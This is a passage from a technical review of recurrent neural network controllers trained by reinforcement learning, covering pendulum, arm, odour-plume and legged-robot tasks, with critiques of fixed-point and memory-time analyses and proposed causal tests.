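Across five training runs, the stable point's distance from its final position correlated with the network's final reward minus its current reward. Huang and colleagues take this as a direct link between the geometry of the activity and performance. But both quantities are measured relative to the end of training, so both reach zero there, and almost anything that settled gradually during training would show a similar correlation. A better test would be to shift the stable point of a trained network, for instance with a small constant input, and measure how much reward the network loses.

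The five longest memory times, calculated from the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, rose during training and then fell. Huang and colleagues call this pattern "explore then compress". In their interpretation, the network first gathers information over longer periods and later keeps only what the task needs. Short memories do fit the task, because two successive angles are enough to estimate velocity. But the rise could also have another cause. When a pair of fixed points appears, an eigenvalue passes through 1 and the corresponding memory time becomes very long, whether or not the network uses the memory. Erasing the hidden state at different stages of training and counting the steps the controller needs to recover would show how much of the past it was using. The study, a short conference paper, does not include this test.

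### Crossing trajectories

Engineers usually draw a pendulum's motion in a plane with the angle on one axis and the angular velocity on the other. If the pendulum has no controller, or has a controller that sees both quantities and has no memory, each point in this plane determines the motion that follows. With a recurrent controller, the same point can lead to many different motions, because the motion also depends on the network's hidden state.

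An angle-only controller can respond differently to the same pendulum state because its hidden state depends on earlier inputs. For example, the pendulum might be 30 degrees from upright and falling at 1 radian per second. If the episode has just begun, the network has received only one angle, which doesn't indicate which way the pendulum is moving. If the pendulum has been falling for several steps, the network has received a series of angles that does. If the controller applies full torque in opposite directions in the two cases, the velocities differ by 0.6 radians per second after one 0.05-second step. In the plane of angle and velocity, two paths then leave the same point, as if the physics were random. In the joint state of pendulum and network, the paths start at different points because the hidden states differ.

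Averaging makes the problem worse because it hides the split. If an analyst bins the plane and draws the mean change in each bin, two opposite movements can cancel and look like a fixed point, although no trajectory stops there. Maps of the policy have the same weakness. Huang and colleagues plotted torque against angle and angular velocity for networks that received the velocity and networks that did not, and found a sharper boundary between positive and negative torque in those that received it. These networks may have had a more precise policy, but averaging could also explain the difference. If an angle-only network switches sharply at a boundary that depends on its memory, a map that averages over many hidden states will show a gradual change and torques that the network never applies.

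Observation delay causes the same crossings, even when the policy has no memory. A simple check is to collect moments with nearly the same angle and velocity and compare the torques. If the torques differ by more than the policy's randomness can explain, the portrait needs more coordinates, such as earlier observations or some components of the hidden state.

### Rotations in arm controllers

Neuroscientists have disagreed for years about the cause of a similar pattern in monkeys. During a reach, the activity of neurons in the motor cortex rotates when plotted in a suitable plane. One explanation is that recurrent connections in the cortex generate the rotation. *Motor Control*, a commentary in eLife, describes a 2015 result that supported this explanation, in which a recurrent network trained to produce the muscle activity for movements developed similar rotations.

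Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021) trained networks to control a simulated arm that sent sensory feedback to the network. The activity rotated even in networks without recurrent connections, and the feedback signals rotated too. Recordings from monkeys showed rotations in both the motor cortex and the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body.

The point mass gives a simple example of how this can happen. Suppose the controller now receives both the position x and the velocity y, and pushes by −0.1x − 0.3y. Position and velocity then spiral in to zero, circling once about every 20 steps. Suppose also that 100 units each respond to their own weighted sum of x and y, with no connections among them. Their activity spirals along with x and y. An analyst who recorded only these units and fitted a rule of the form r(t+1) = M r(t) would get a perfect fit, with eigenvalues of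 0.85 ± 0.28i. These eigenvalues describe a decaying rotation, but the loop between controller and mass produces it. The network's recurrent weights are all zero, and if the observations stopped, its activity would vanish at the next step. Delay makes this kind of rotation more likely.

So a rotation in recorded activity does not show what produces it. Interventions can, because recurrence and feedback lead to different predictions.

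| Experiment | If recurrence generates the rotation | If feedback generates it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold the feedback constant in mid-movement | Activity goes on rotating for a while | Rotation stops |
| Set the recurrent weights to zero and replay recorded feedback | Rotation disappears | Rotation remains |
| Push the limb | Rotation largely keeps its course | Rotation changes along with the limb's movement |
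| Displace the hidden state while replaying the feedback | The displacement rotates as it fades | The displacement fades without rotating |

Two of these experiments need replayed feedback. Without it, removing the recurrent weights may also ruin control of the arm, and the activity would then change simply because the arm moves differently. Kalidindi and colleagues instead trained a new network without recurrence. Their result shows that rotations do not require recurrence, but a network with recurrent connections may still use them to produce rotations. Many controllers will give mixed results because both the recurrent connections and the feedback contribute.

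Statistical methods can partly replace interventions that are difficult to carry out. *BRAID* (2025) models neural recordings together with behaviour, and includes measured inputs so that their dynamics are not mistaken for the network's own. *InputDSA* (Huang, Ostrow, Singh, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) fits one matrix for a network's intrinsic dynamics and another for the effect of its inputs, and compares networks on each. In a test on simulated 20-variable systems with only two variables observed, it scored 0.94 out of 1 at grouping systems with the same intrinsic dynamics, while a fit that ignored the inputs scored 0.60. Among networks trained by reinforcement learning, the successful ones had similar dynamics and the unsuccessful ones varied more.

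The inputs in that simulation were random and did not depend on the network's activity. Feedback in a closed loop does, which can make it impossible to separate the effects of recurrence and feedback. In the 100-unit example, the activity is an exact function of the feedback, so a fit that attributes the rotation entirely to recurrence could match the data as well as one that attributes it entirely to feedback. Random pushes to the mass would make the two separable, because they would change the feedback in ways that could not be predicted from earlier activity.

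In more recent models, the body also plays a large part in shaping the activity. Kalidindi and Crevecoeur (2026), in *Feedback control of random networks*, coupled a randomly connected linear network to a model limb and calculated the optimal way to feed sensory signals into the network for each task. Although the network stayed the same across tasks, it reproduced the rotations seen during movement and the way motor cortex encodes several features of a movement beforehand. Codol, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-like neural dynamics for behavioral control develop through reinforcement learning*, trained recurrent networks to move a model of a primate arm. Networks trained by reinforcement resembled monkey motor cortex more closely than networks trained on correct outputs, but only if the model arm had realistic biomechanics. This dependence on the arm fits the idea that the loop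 shapes the activity, though a resemblance can't show how much each part of the loop contributes.

The environment can make a network's hidden state repeat even without a limb. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* attributes the repeating pattern in its trained agents to the resets between episodes. The agents kept their hidden state through each reset, but the resets made similar observations recur, which made the hidden state repeat at the same rhythm.

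### What feedback makes easy to learn

If feedback shapes a network's activity so strongly, it may also limit what the network can learn if it changes only how it uses its inputs. *Feedback control of recurrent circuits imposes dynamical constraints on learning* (Gurnani et al., 2026) tested this with a model of a brain-computer interface. In experiments with these interfaces, a monkey moves a cursor through a decoder, a fixed formula that converts neural activity into cursor movement. Researchers can then change the decoder and watch the monkey adapt. Monkeys adapt more easily when the new decoder relies on combinations of activity that the neurons already produce.

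The model network moved a cursor to one of eight targets. A decoder set the cursor's velocity, and the network received the cursor's position error as immediate feedback. Eight principal components captured most of the trained network's activity. Gurnani et al. then made two kinds of new decoder. "Within-manifold" decoders reshuffled how the eight components affected the cursor. "Outside-manifold" decoders reshuffled how the units contributed to the components, so that the cursor depended on patterns the network rarely produced. The network had 200 trials to adapt, during which only its input weights could change.

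With within-manifold decoders, the median network achieved 90 percent of the possible improvement in hit rate, compared with 40 percent for outside-manifold decoders. Gurnani et al. explain the difference by controllability, or how easily inputs can move the activity in a given direction. At any state, feedback could easily move the activity in only a few directions. The outside-manifold decoders overlapped with these directions less than half as much as the within-manifold decoders did.

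The best evidence from Gurnani et al. comes from changing the feedback. When feedback reached the network through four channels, outside-manifold decoders remained hard to learn, even when the network that processed the feedback had more trainable weights. With twelve channels, networks learned both within-manifold and outside-manifold decoders well. Networks learned both kinds almost perfectly when the recurrent weights could change instead of the input weights, but their activity changed more than monkeys' neural activity does. The original model still needed slow recurrent processing to turn an error into a correction that unfolded over time.

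Gurnani et al. compared vector fields before and after learning and paid less attention to fixed points, because a network can hit a target by passing through it, even if it can't stop there. On average, the vector field changed by only about 15 percent for within-manifold decoders and 21 percent for outside-manifold ones, but along the direction that moved the cursor it changed by about 90 and 119 percent, respectively.

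A regression on controllability and the change in the feedback-driven part of the vector field explained 69 percent of the variance in improvement. Regressions on geometric measures, such as the angle between the old and new decoders, explained 35 to 41 percent. The 69 percent includes the average difference between the two kinds of decoder. The regression also cannot forecast how well a network will adapt, because the change in the vector field is known only after the network has learned.

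The journal's reviewers were favourable but had reservations. One wanted further analysis of controllability and of the difference between learning through inputs and through recurrence, and a clearer account of how strong some results were. The other pointed out that most analyses did not separate preparation from movement, that the rules for selecting decoders might themselves be related to learning speed, and that the comparison with monkeys lacked numbers. In a provisional reply, Gurnani et al. reported that their dynamical measures explained 30 percent of the variation in improvement within each kind of decoder and 19 percent of the variation in learning speed, while geometric measures explained none of it. Most changes in the model's activity were similar in size to those in published monkey data, but the change along the decoder that matched the network's original activity was about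 40 percent in the model and 5 to 20 percent in monkeys. The model also has no sensory delay, whereas visual feedback takes roughly 60 milliseconds to reach the motor cortex.

### Memory as a value gradient

Fixed points and vector fields describe how a hidden state moves, but not what it represents. Researchers usually interpret it as a belief, a probability distribution over what the controller cannot observe. In *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) argue that a controller needs only the part of the belief that determines the best action.

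Let V be the lowest total cost that any controller could still achieve from the current state. Its gradient, λ, gives the rate at which that cost changes with each variable of the state. Control theorists call λ the co-state. If an action u costs ½ρu² and changes the state at the rate gu, the best action balances its own cost against its effect on V:

u = −gᵀλ/ρ.

For a frictionless mass in continuous time, with position x, velocity y and a running cost of ½x² + ½ρu², setting ρ = 1 gives

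λ = (√2 x + y, x + √2 y), u = −(x + √2 y).

A push acts directly only on the velocity, so the best action depends only on the second component of λ. If the penalty on pushes is 16 times as large, that component becomes 4x + 11.3y, which doubles the weight of velocity relative to position. A belief about x and y would not change, because the sensors and the physics are the same.

In this example λ is a mixture of x and y, so any memory that contains x and y also contains λ, and vice versa. More generally, for linear systems with Gaussian noise, Leeftink and colleagues show that a recurrent network can store λ calculated from its best estimate of the state. They therefore describe the belief and value-gradient accounts as nested rather than opposed. They also show that λ changes by a rule that is affine in λ, meaning a matrix times λ plus a term that does not involve λ. Recurrent networks with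 an update of this form, including many recent designs, can reproduce λ exactly if they observe the full state and their weights match the physics and the costs. LSTMs, GRUs and the tanh rule do not have this form.

To separate the two accounts, the researchers needed a nonlinear task, so they chose the FitzHugh–Nagumo system, a two-variable model of a nerve cell that cycles by itself. The controller receives only the voltage and must bring the system to rest. They calculated λ along 500 optimal trajectories, ran trained networks of 64 units from the same starting points, and used a linear formula to predict λ from the hidden states. For comparison, they made the same prediction from the true state, which explained 87 percent of the variance in λ. A network that tracked the state perfectly and did nothing else would reach this figure.

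| Recurrent design | Variance in λ explained, trained on reward only | With value-gradient training added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 73% | 93% |
| GRU | 87% | 95% |
| minGRU | 89% | 92% |
| minLSTM | 86% | 92% |
| LRU | 87% | 87% |
| S6 | 91% | 92% |

Among the networks trained only on reward, only S6 clearly exceeded the yardstick, which Leeftink and colleagues recalculated for the states each network visited. Most reward-trained networks therefore showed no sign of the value gradient beyond what state tracking would provide. The networks in the right-hand column were trained with an extra term that pushed the hidden state towards the gradient of the network that estimates future cost, and all designs except LRU then clearly exceeded the yardstick. The same term improved the average performance of LSTM, GRU and S6 controllers on two simulated humanoid robots, though S6 gained little.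 These results support using the value gradient as a training target, but they don't show that ordinary training produces it.

Even a score above the yardstick doesn't show that a network uses λ. A hidden state with 64 units can contain nonlinear functions of the system's state, and a linear formula could extract part of λ from them even if the network didn't use it. The networks also had linear readouts, and the best action in this task is proportional to one of the two components of λ, so any network that acted almost optimally would have to contain that component. A causal test would shift the hidden state along the direction that encodes the other component and check whether later actions change as the theory predicts.

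A list of fixed points predicts where the hidden state will settle and how it will respond to small disturbances. The value-gradient account predicts what the memory should contain at every moment, even far from any fixed point, and how that content should differ between networks trained with different cost functions. This account is of little use where V has a kink, as it does when the pendulum hangs at rest, because swinging it up to the left or to the right is equally good. If V were smooth there, symmetry would make its gradient zero, and the best action would be to apply no torque and leave the pendulum hanging. Huang and colleagues also found their unstable fixed point at the hanging position.

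## Tracking an odour plume with intermittent and noisy input

The pendulum and arm controllers received a useful observation at every step. An agent tracking an odour to its source does not, because turbulent air breaks the odour into patches. Even inside the plume, the agent detects the odour only intermittently, and the patchiness makes the local concentration gradient a poor guide to the source. Flying insects cope by surging upwind when they smell the odour and casting from side to side across the wind when they lose it. In *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes*, Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks on a simulated version of the task and studied them mainly as dynamical systems.

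### The plume and the networks

The simulated source releases about 100 puffs of odour per second. A uniform wind of 0.5 metres per second carries them across a flat arena of 12 by 10 metres, and random noise shifts each puff sideways. A puff starts with a radius of 1 centimetre and grows by 1 centimetre per second, while its concentration falls with the cube of the radius. After ten seconds the puff is about 5 metres downwind, with roughly 1/1,300 of its original concentration.

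At each 0.04-second step, the agent receives the odour concentration at its location and the two components of the wind relative to its body, but not its position or compass heading. It then chooses how sharply to turn and how fast to move forward, up to 45 degrees and 10 centimetres per step. The recurrent part of the network has 64 units and follows the plain tanh rule. Two small feedforward networks take its hidden state as input. One selects the action, and the other estimates future reward and is used only in training.

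The study first appeared as a preprint, *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes* (2021), which contains more detail on training. An agent earned 100 points for coming within 20 centimetres of the source and a small reward each time it moved closer. It lost a small amount for every step and 10 points for straying more than 2 metres from the plume. Training began with a million steps in constant wind and continued with four million in wind that changed direction about every three seconds.

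Singh and colleagues trained 14 networks from different random weights and analysed the five that reached the source most often. Performance varied considerably between training runs, so the findings describe successful networks rather than typical ones. The tests used 240 episodes per wind condition, one for each combination of 15 starting positions, eight headings and two starting times. Each episode lasted at most 300 steps, or 12 seconds. The wind was constant in one condition, turned once by 45 degrees in another, and turned repeatedly at random in a third. A "sparse" condition had constant wind but only 40 percent as many puffs.

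### Tracking, recovering and lost

Singh and colleagues divided the agents' flight into three behaviours, based on the time since the last contact with odour. In "tracking", contacts are less than half a second apart, and the agent flies straight towards the source or skims the plume's edge, moving in and out of it. In "recovering", about half a second after losing the odour, it makes large, irregular movements, mostly across the wind. In "lost", usually after more than a second, it spirals or swings from side to side, often while drifting slowly in an arbitrary direction. Insects, by contrast, typically cast across the wind in gradually widening sweeps.

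The researchers set the boundaries between the behaviours by eye, separately for each agent. They counted two agents as "lost" after 25 steps without odour, and another after 38. The categories help describe the flights, but they don't establish that the network has three separate modes.

When the wind turned, an agent well inside the plume carried on until it reached the edge. An agent following the edge swung further in and out of the plume to keep up with it. If that failed, the agent went through the recovering and lost behaviours until it detected the odour again.

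### Following the plume's centreline

Flying upwind leads to the source only if the wind has been steady. When the wind turns by 45 degrees, it pushes all the existing puffs sideways together, so the older part of the plume moves but keeps its original orientation. An agent that turned directly into the new wind would soon leave this older part.

Singh and colleagues compared each agent's direction of travel with the current wind and with the centreline of the nearby plume, which they calculated by simulating puffs without the sideways noise. After the wind turned once, the agents travelled mostly along the centreline and at about 45 degrees to the wind. The agents also followed the centreline when the wind turned repeatedly, and all five showed the same pattern. The researchers predict that insects will show it too, most clearly in wind that changes direction.

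The result rules out a policy of simply flying into the current wind, but it doesn't show that the network represents the centreline. The comparison used only successful episodes, and only the parts where the agent encountered odour often. Any agent that stays in contact with a long, narrow plume while getting closer to the source has to travel roughly along it, whatever rule it follows. For example, it could keep its heading while it detects odour and turn back after leaving the plume. A better test would be to give the network a false sequence of odour contacts that suggests a plume at a different angle, and see whether the agent turns to follow it.

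### How much of the past the agents need

To measure how much memory helps, Singh and colleagues also trained feedforward networks with a fixed window of past observations, 2 to 12 steps long. The recurrent networks reached the source more often in every wind condition, and their advantage was largest when the wind changed direction. Longer windows helped the feedforward networks in changing wind but made no significant difference in constant wind, where a few recent observations seem to be enough.

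Even the longest window covered only about half a second. Once the window contains no odour, a feedforward network cannot distinguish one second without odour from five, so it cannot time a long search. The trend among the feedforward networks is better evidence for the value of memory than their comparison with recurrent networks, because only the window length varied among them. The recurrent networks trained for five million steps with an easier first stage, while the feedforward networks trained for two million steps without it, although the preprint reports that this stage did not help feedforward networks.

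In *Emergence of a Flow-Assisted Casting Strategy for Olfactory Navigation*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied memory in recurrent agents by changing the length of the experience segments used for training. The agents searched the swirling wake behind a cylinder and sensed the concentration, its gradient and the local flow. In one difficult setting, agents trained on segments of five observations found the source in 0.2 percent of trials, while agents trained on segments of ten found it in 84.7 percent. Across settings, the success rate was close to zero for segments shorter than about six observations, peaked at around ten and then slowly declined.

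Zhao and colleagues explain the peak with a geometric model in which the agent sweeps a widening sector after losing the odour. An agent with too short a memory stops searching before it has covered the sector, while one with too long a memory searches broadly when it could be moving forward. But shorter segments also give more varied training data, so the decline beyond ten observations may be partly an effect of training rather than of longer memory.

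### Activity without fixed points

The first five to eight principal components captured 90 percent of the variance in the activity of the 64 units. Singh and colleagues looked for fixed points in the networks, as earlier studies had done, and found none. They describe the activity as two overlapping regimes with a shapeless region between them. While the agent tracks the plume, its hidden state loops through a funnel-shaped region, and while it is lost, the state follows a nearly periodic cycle. Both shapes appeared in four of the five agents. The cycles took 17 to 28 steps, or about 0.7 to 1.1 seconds.

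A tanh network with constant input must have at least one fixed point. Its update rule is continuous and maps any list of activities between −1 and 1 to another such list, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a rule leaves some point unchanged. The failure to find any fixed points can therefore mean only that the search did not reach them, perhaps because they are unstable or far from the states that the agents visit. The hidden state never comes to rest in use, which is unsurprising because the agent keeps moving and its observations keep changing until the episode ends.

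Fixed-point analysis would also have left part of the behaviour unexplained. *From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026), a study of networks of piecewise-linear units, notes that such analysis is local and does not describe transitions between different local dynamics. In plume tracking, those transitions let the agent recover after losing the odour.

Like the rotations in arm controllers, the cycle in the lost regime may be driven by changing input. A lost agent smells nothing, so its odour input is constant, but its wind input changes as it turns. If it circles once every 17 steps, it turns by about 21 degrees per step, and the wind direction relative to its body rotates at the same rate. A network with no recurrent connections could trace a ring in response, so the test is again to hold the input constant and see whether the activity keeps circling. Showing that the cycle is a true limit cycle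 also requires disturbing the state and checking that it returns to the cycle.

The preprint also compares how quickly the hidden state enters each regime. Singh and colleagues computed two reference points by averaging the activity in the last second of episodes, separately for successful episodes and for those in which the agent flew out of bounds. They counted the state as having entered a regime when its distance from that regime's reference point fell below half the distance between the two points. In four of the five agents, the state took longer to enter the lost regime after leaving the plume than to enter the tracking regime after finding it. Flies show a similar asymmetry, taking about twice as long to start casting after losing an odour as to surge after meeting one.

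This asymmetry makes sense for the task because a single puff shows that the agent is in the plume, whereas brief gaps are common inside the plume and so don't show that the agent has left. *Q-learning with temporal memory to navigate turbulence* reports that a simpler learning agent does best with a memory that lets it ignore gaps within the plume and start a recovery strategy outside it. The measured durations are less certain than the direction of the difference. The reference point for the lost regime is an average over about one full cycle, so it probably lies near the middle of the ring, where the hidden state may never go. The time of entry then depends partly on the size of the ring. The main text of the journal version omits this analysis.

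### Memory times along a trajectory

Without fixed points to work from, Singh and colleagues calculated the Jacobian at the states the network passed through. They converted each stable eigenvalue λ into a memory time with the same formula that gives the time constant at a fixed point:

τ = 1 / |ln |λ||.

For an eigenvalue of magnitude 0.926, the logarithm is −0.0769, so τ is 13.0 steps, or 0.52 seconds.

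The researchers did this at all 1,738 steps of six episodes, three of them successful, and averaged the times for the stable eigenvalues. For agent 3 in the table, which they describe in most detail, the longest averages were 56.5, 13.0 and 7.7 steps. Constant eigenvalues of about 0.982, 0.926 and 0.878 would give the same times.

| Agent | Three longest memory times (steps) | Period of the cycle when lost (steps) | Steps without odour before "lost" |
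| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 116.5, 81.5, 16.9 | 19 | 30 |
| 2 | 95.7, 61.7, 16.6 | no clear cycle | 25 |
| 3 | 56.5, 13.0, 7.7 | 17 | 35 |
| 4 | 86.4, 51.8, 15.1 | 28 | 38 |
| 5 | 86.2, 27.4, 8.6 | 18 | 25 |

Most memory times were below 12 steps, or about half a second, and Singh and colleagues conclude that plume tracking mainly requires short memories. The few long memories could still be essential, since an agent must remember that it has gone more than a second without odour to behave as lost.

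Averaging τ tends to exaggerate how long information lasts. If τ alternates between 10 and 100 steps along the same direction, its average is 55 steps. But a small deviation decays at an average rate of (1/10 + 1/100)/2 = 0.055 per step, which gives a memory time of about 18 steps.

A more basic difficulty is that the eigenvectors change from step to step. At a fixed point, the network applies the same Jacobian at every step, so the eigenvalues determine how long a deviation lasts. Along a trajectory, it applies a sequence of different matrices, and their individual eigenvalues do not determine how their product affects a deviation. Suppose a matrix A turns the deviation (x, y) into (2y, 0), and B turns it into (0, 2x). Both have only zero eigenvalues, and applying either one twice erases any deviation. But applying A and then B turns (0, 1) into (2, 0) and then into (0, 4), so alternating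 them makes the deviation grow. Researchers can avoid this problem by multiplying the Jacobians in order and measuring how much the product stretches or shrinks a deviation.

Singh and colleagues also set the input to zero in these calculations, although the wind was always blowing in the simulation. In a tanh network, the input affects how close each unit is to saturation and therefore changes the Jacobian. The eigenvalues cover only memory inside the network, but the agent's heading and position also carry information about its past actions from one step to the next.

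A more direct way to measure memory is to give the network an odour pulse and time how long its effect lasts. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* did this for networks with a single fixed point. It started each network at that point and counted the steps until the activity had almost returned. For a plume tracker, a researcher could run two copies of the network on the same recorded inputs, add one odour contact to one copy, and count the steps until their hidden states match again. Repeating the test with the agents free to move would show how much longer the contact affects behaviour through the environment.

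### Unstable weights

Before training, all eigenvalues of the recurrent weight matrix W had magnitudes below 1. After training, several had magnitudes above 1, and each of the five agents had at least one real eigenvalue greater than 1. Singh and colleagues suggest that these unstable eigenvalues, together with the input, drive the network's activity.

The eigenvalues of W describe how small deviations from zero activity evolve when the network has no input or constant offset. If an eigenvalue is above 1, the activity does not stay at zero, although tanh still limits it, as in the one-unit memory.

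A network with such an eigenvalue can still be stable in the states it visits during flight. If every unit were at 0.8 or −0.8, each would respond to small changes only 36 percent as strongly as at zero, and an eigenvalue of 2 in W would become 0.72 in the Jacobian. The loop with the environment can also be stable when W is not, as in the point-mass example with an eigenvalue of −1.1. To test whether the agents need their unstable directions, a researcher could reduce those eigenvalues below 1, leave the others unchanged, and run the agents again.

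Singh and colleagues report that training shortened the networks' memory times, which could exceed the length of an episode before training. Saturation, rather than learning, may account for some of this decrease, because they calculated the untrained times from W but the trained times from Jacobians along flights, where saturation usually weakens the units' responses.

### Decoding a quantity and showing that the network uses it

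Singh and colleagues found four quantities in the hidden state that no single observation contains: the agent's heading relative to the ground, the time since its last contact with odour, a running average of concentration and a running average of odour encounters. Each contact counts as one encounter, recorded at its first step. A linear fit worked best with an average over about 0.3 seconds for concentration and 1.9 seconds for encounters. The researchers report an average R² of 0.91 for concentration and 0.59 for encounters, although the five concentration values they list average 0.90.

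A good fit for recent concentration is expected, because each input drives the units and its effect fades over several steps. Almost any recurrent network with short memory will therefore contain something like a running average. Time since the last odour can appear in the same way. If a trace starts at 1 and loses 10 percent per step, it is 0.35 after ten steps without odour and 0.07 after 25, so the elapsed time can be read from its value even if nothing in the network works as a clock. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, units responded to the time since an observation both before and after training. Decoding the same quantities from untrained plume networks would show how much of the encoding is due to learning.

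To connect the four quantities with behaviour, Singh and colleagues trained a random forest classifier to predict the agents' actions, sorted into six combinations of turning and speed. Depending on the agent, the classifier was right 49 to 74 percent of the time with current observations alone, and 67 to 84 percent with the four quantities added. They also shuffled the values of each quantity in turn to measure its importance to the prediction, and time since the last odour was always among the top two.

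This shows that the past helps predict the agents' actions, but not that the network uses these particular quantities. The classifier received values calculated from the recordings, and shuffling them changed nothing inside the agent. The four quantities are also correlated, so one can predict an action because it varies with another that the network uses.

Suppose a researcher finds the direction in the hidden state that encodes time since the last odour. To test causally whether the network uses this direction as a timer, they could take the state's value along it 35 steps after the last contact and copy it into the state at 5 steps in the same gap. If the network does use it as a timer, the agent should start its lost behaviour about 30 steps early. Copying the 5-step value into the state at 35 steps should delay that behaviour. Moving the state the same distance in a random direction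 should have much less effect. The copy has to be made during a gap, because the next puff of odour would overwrite it.

Piro, Carbone and colleagues (2026), in *Smart strategies to navigate turbulent odor plumes reorienting to local wind*, showed that an agent can find an odour source with very little memory. Their agent has no neural network. It tracks the time since its last odour detection and a running estimate of the wind direction, and uses a learned table to choose whether to move upwind, downwind or to either side for each value of that time. In simulated turbulence with a mild average wind, it reached the source in about 90 percent of episodes, compared with 50 to 70 percent for a tuned version of the insects' cast-and-surge strategy. Given an estimate of the wind, the time since the last detection can therefore be enough to organise a search. The networks of Singh and colleagues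 may not search this way, however, because a different internal quantity could produce similar flights.

### What starts and ends a search

Singh and colleagues did not identify which units compute the four quantities. They analysed the activity of the whole population and did not silence units or trace the connections between them, so they could not say whether the running averages depend on a few units or most of the network.

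They also did not explain what makes an agent switch from tracking to searching. Their regimes describe only the activity before and after the change. The hidden state might cross a boundary and move quickly to the other regime. Or it might drift gradually while the feedforward network that chooses the action responds abruptly once some value passes a threshold. In the second case, even a complete map of the recurrent dynamics would not show the switch. A researcher could distinguish between these possibilities by moving the hidden state in small steps from a tracking state to a lost one and recording both the immediate action and the activity that follows.

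Later work has compared populations of agents more than it has traced mechanisms. Huang and colleagues trained 15 new plume trackers and used InputDSA to compare the five best, which found the source in 20 to 65 percent of episodes, with five that never found it. The two groups differed in how inputs affected their activity but not significantly in their intrinsic dynamics. In the successful agents, odour and wind drove activity along more directions. They conclude that success relies on responses to input rather than on internal memory, but the comparison does not show that memory is unnecessary, because an agent with adequate memory can still fail if it responds badly to its input.

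An agent's body also affects its recurrent activity. *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning to understand Odor Plume Tracking*, a preliminary comparison of walking and flying agents in a physics simulator, found that walkers paused and searched nearby after losing the plume, while fliers made broad turns. The walkers' recurrent activity also occupied fewer dimensions. The walkers moved more slowly and had a limited ability to turn, so part of this difference may reflect simpler sequences of observations rather than a simpler way of deciding when to search.

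## Walking robots and game-playing agents: recovery from disturbance

A walking robot repeats nearly the same movement at every stride, so researchers can push it and measure how quickly it returns to its rhythm. *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots* (Rush, Heckman and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to relate such recoveries to the fixed points of a recurrent controller.

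They simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Every 20 milliseconds, its controller receives 36 signals, including the body's velocity and tilt, the angles and speeds of the joints, and the commanded velocity. It then sets the torques of 12 joints. Its memory is an LSTM with 128 cells. Each cell has a stored value and an output calculated from it, so the hidden state has 256 numbers.

Rush and colleagues compared a controller that had a training window of 16 steps (320 milliseconds) with one that had a window of 4 steps (80 milliseconds). The window is the number of steps over which training traces an error back to earlier activity.

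### Pushes and fixed points

To measure robustness, researchers pushed walking robots sideways for 100 or 200 milliseconds and counted how many recovered, testing 100 robots for each combination of controller, force and duration. They also searched each controller's network for fixed points with the sensory input set to zero.

| | 16-step controller | 4-step controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest pushes with reliable recovery, one for each side (times body weight) | 3.5 and 3 | 2.5 and 1.5 |
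| Attractors | 2 | 2 |
| Saddles | 1 | 4 |
| Marginally stable points | 0 | 1 |
| Behaviour when told to stand | stands still | steps in place |

Training exposed both controllers to random pushes of no more than 0.23 times body weight along any axis. Memory alone did not make the robots robust. The 4-step controller did worse than a network with no memory, and when all the networks were trained without pushes, the memoryless one did better than both recurrent ones.

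In the sturdier network, the saddle lay between the two attractors, with its single unstable direction pointing towards them. All three lay in the middle of the loop that the hidden state follows during walking. Rush and colleagues link the 4-step network's extra saddles to its poorer balance.

The fixed points describe a situation that does not occur during walking, because the observations change throughout each stride. Other inputs may give other fixed points. In the one-unit memory, a constant input of 0.53 was enough to remove two of the three fixed points. The fixed points also do not explain the stepping in place, because a network resting at a fixed point sends constant torques. The stepping must come either from sensory feedback or from a limit cycle, which would not appear in a list of fixed points.

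The comparison also uses only one network of each kind, and the two differ in training window as well as robustness. Rush's doctoral thesis, *Neural Basis of Locomotion in Legged Robots* (2024), reports that the arrangement of fixed points becomes more complex as training continues. The number of saddles could therefore reflect how far training had progressed.

*Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* (Rush, Heckman and colleagues, 2024) describes four later controllers, trained with the same 16-step window but on different ground, with and without pushes. After training on flat ground without pushes, robots recovered from 0.05 percent of pushes of twice body weight, compared with 91 percent after training on slopes, stairs and rough terrain. These controllers would allow a better test of whether saddles cause fragility. If they do, the flat-ground controller should have more saddles.

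### Displacing the hidden state

Rush and colleagues also disturbed the network directly. At 2 metres per second, the robot takes about 2.3 strides per second, so the hidden state completes its loop in about 22 time steps. They displaced the hidden state along the first principal component at two moments. A displacement in the direction the state was moving caused a lasting shift in the gait's timing, but after a displacement across that direction, the state returned to the loop and the gait hardly changed. A displacement along the fourth principal component also had little effect.

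A stable limit cycle would respond in this way, because a displacement off the loop shrinks, while a displacement along it only moves the state to an earlier or later point in the cycle. The evidence is limited, however, because *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* describes these tests as three single trials.

The lasting shift also gives some information about how the network and the body influence each other. As a toy version, let θ be the network's position in the stride and φ the body's. Both advance by ω per step and adjust to each other:

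θ(t+1) = θ(t) + ω + p(φ(t) − θ(t))

φ(t+1) = φ(t) + ω + r(θ(t) − φ(t)).

Suppose θ and φ agree until a researcher moves θ forward by D. If p and r are small positive numbers, the two soon agree again, but both are now ahead of schedule by rD/(p + r). With p = 0.3 and r = 0.1, a quarter of the displacement remains. If the network only followed the body, r would be zero and the shift would disappear. The lasting shift in the robot suggests that the hidden state affects the timing of the legs, though it does not show that the network could keep the rhythm without them.

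In *From Data-Fitting to Discovery*, Rush, Jayaram and Humbert (2023) suddenly changed one robot's velocity and found that the controller's hidden state returned to its usual loop within one or two strides. They conclude that the loop is a stable limit cycle. The result comes from a single disturbance, and because the body was free to move, it applies to the combined state of controller and body rather than the controller alone.

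### Walking with the memory cleared

In the abstract of their 2023 study, Rush and colleagues report that the fragile controller kept walking when they set its recurrent state to zero. They take this as a sign that it relied more on its sensors and less on recurrence. The study gives no further details of the experiment, including how long the state stayed at zero, which affects how the result should be interpreted.

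If the LSTM's state was cleared only once, the network could have rebuilt it from the next few observations. Continued walking would show only that the loop can recover from the zero state, and a strongly recurrent network might do that too. If the state was cleared before every step, the LSTM had no access to the past, and continued walking would show that current observations were enough for walking.

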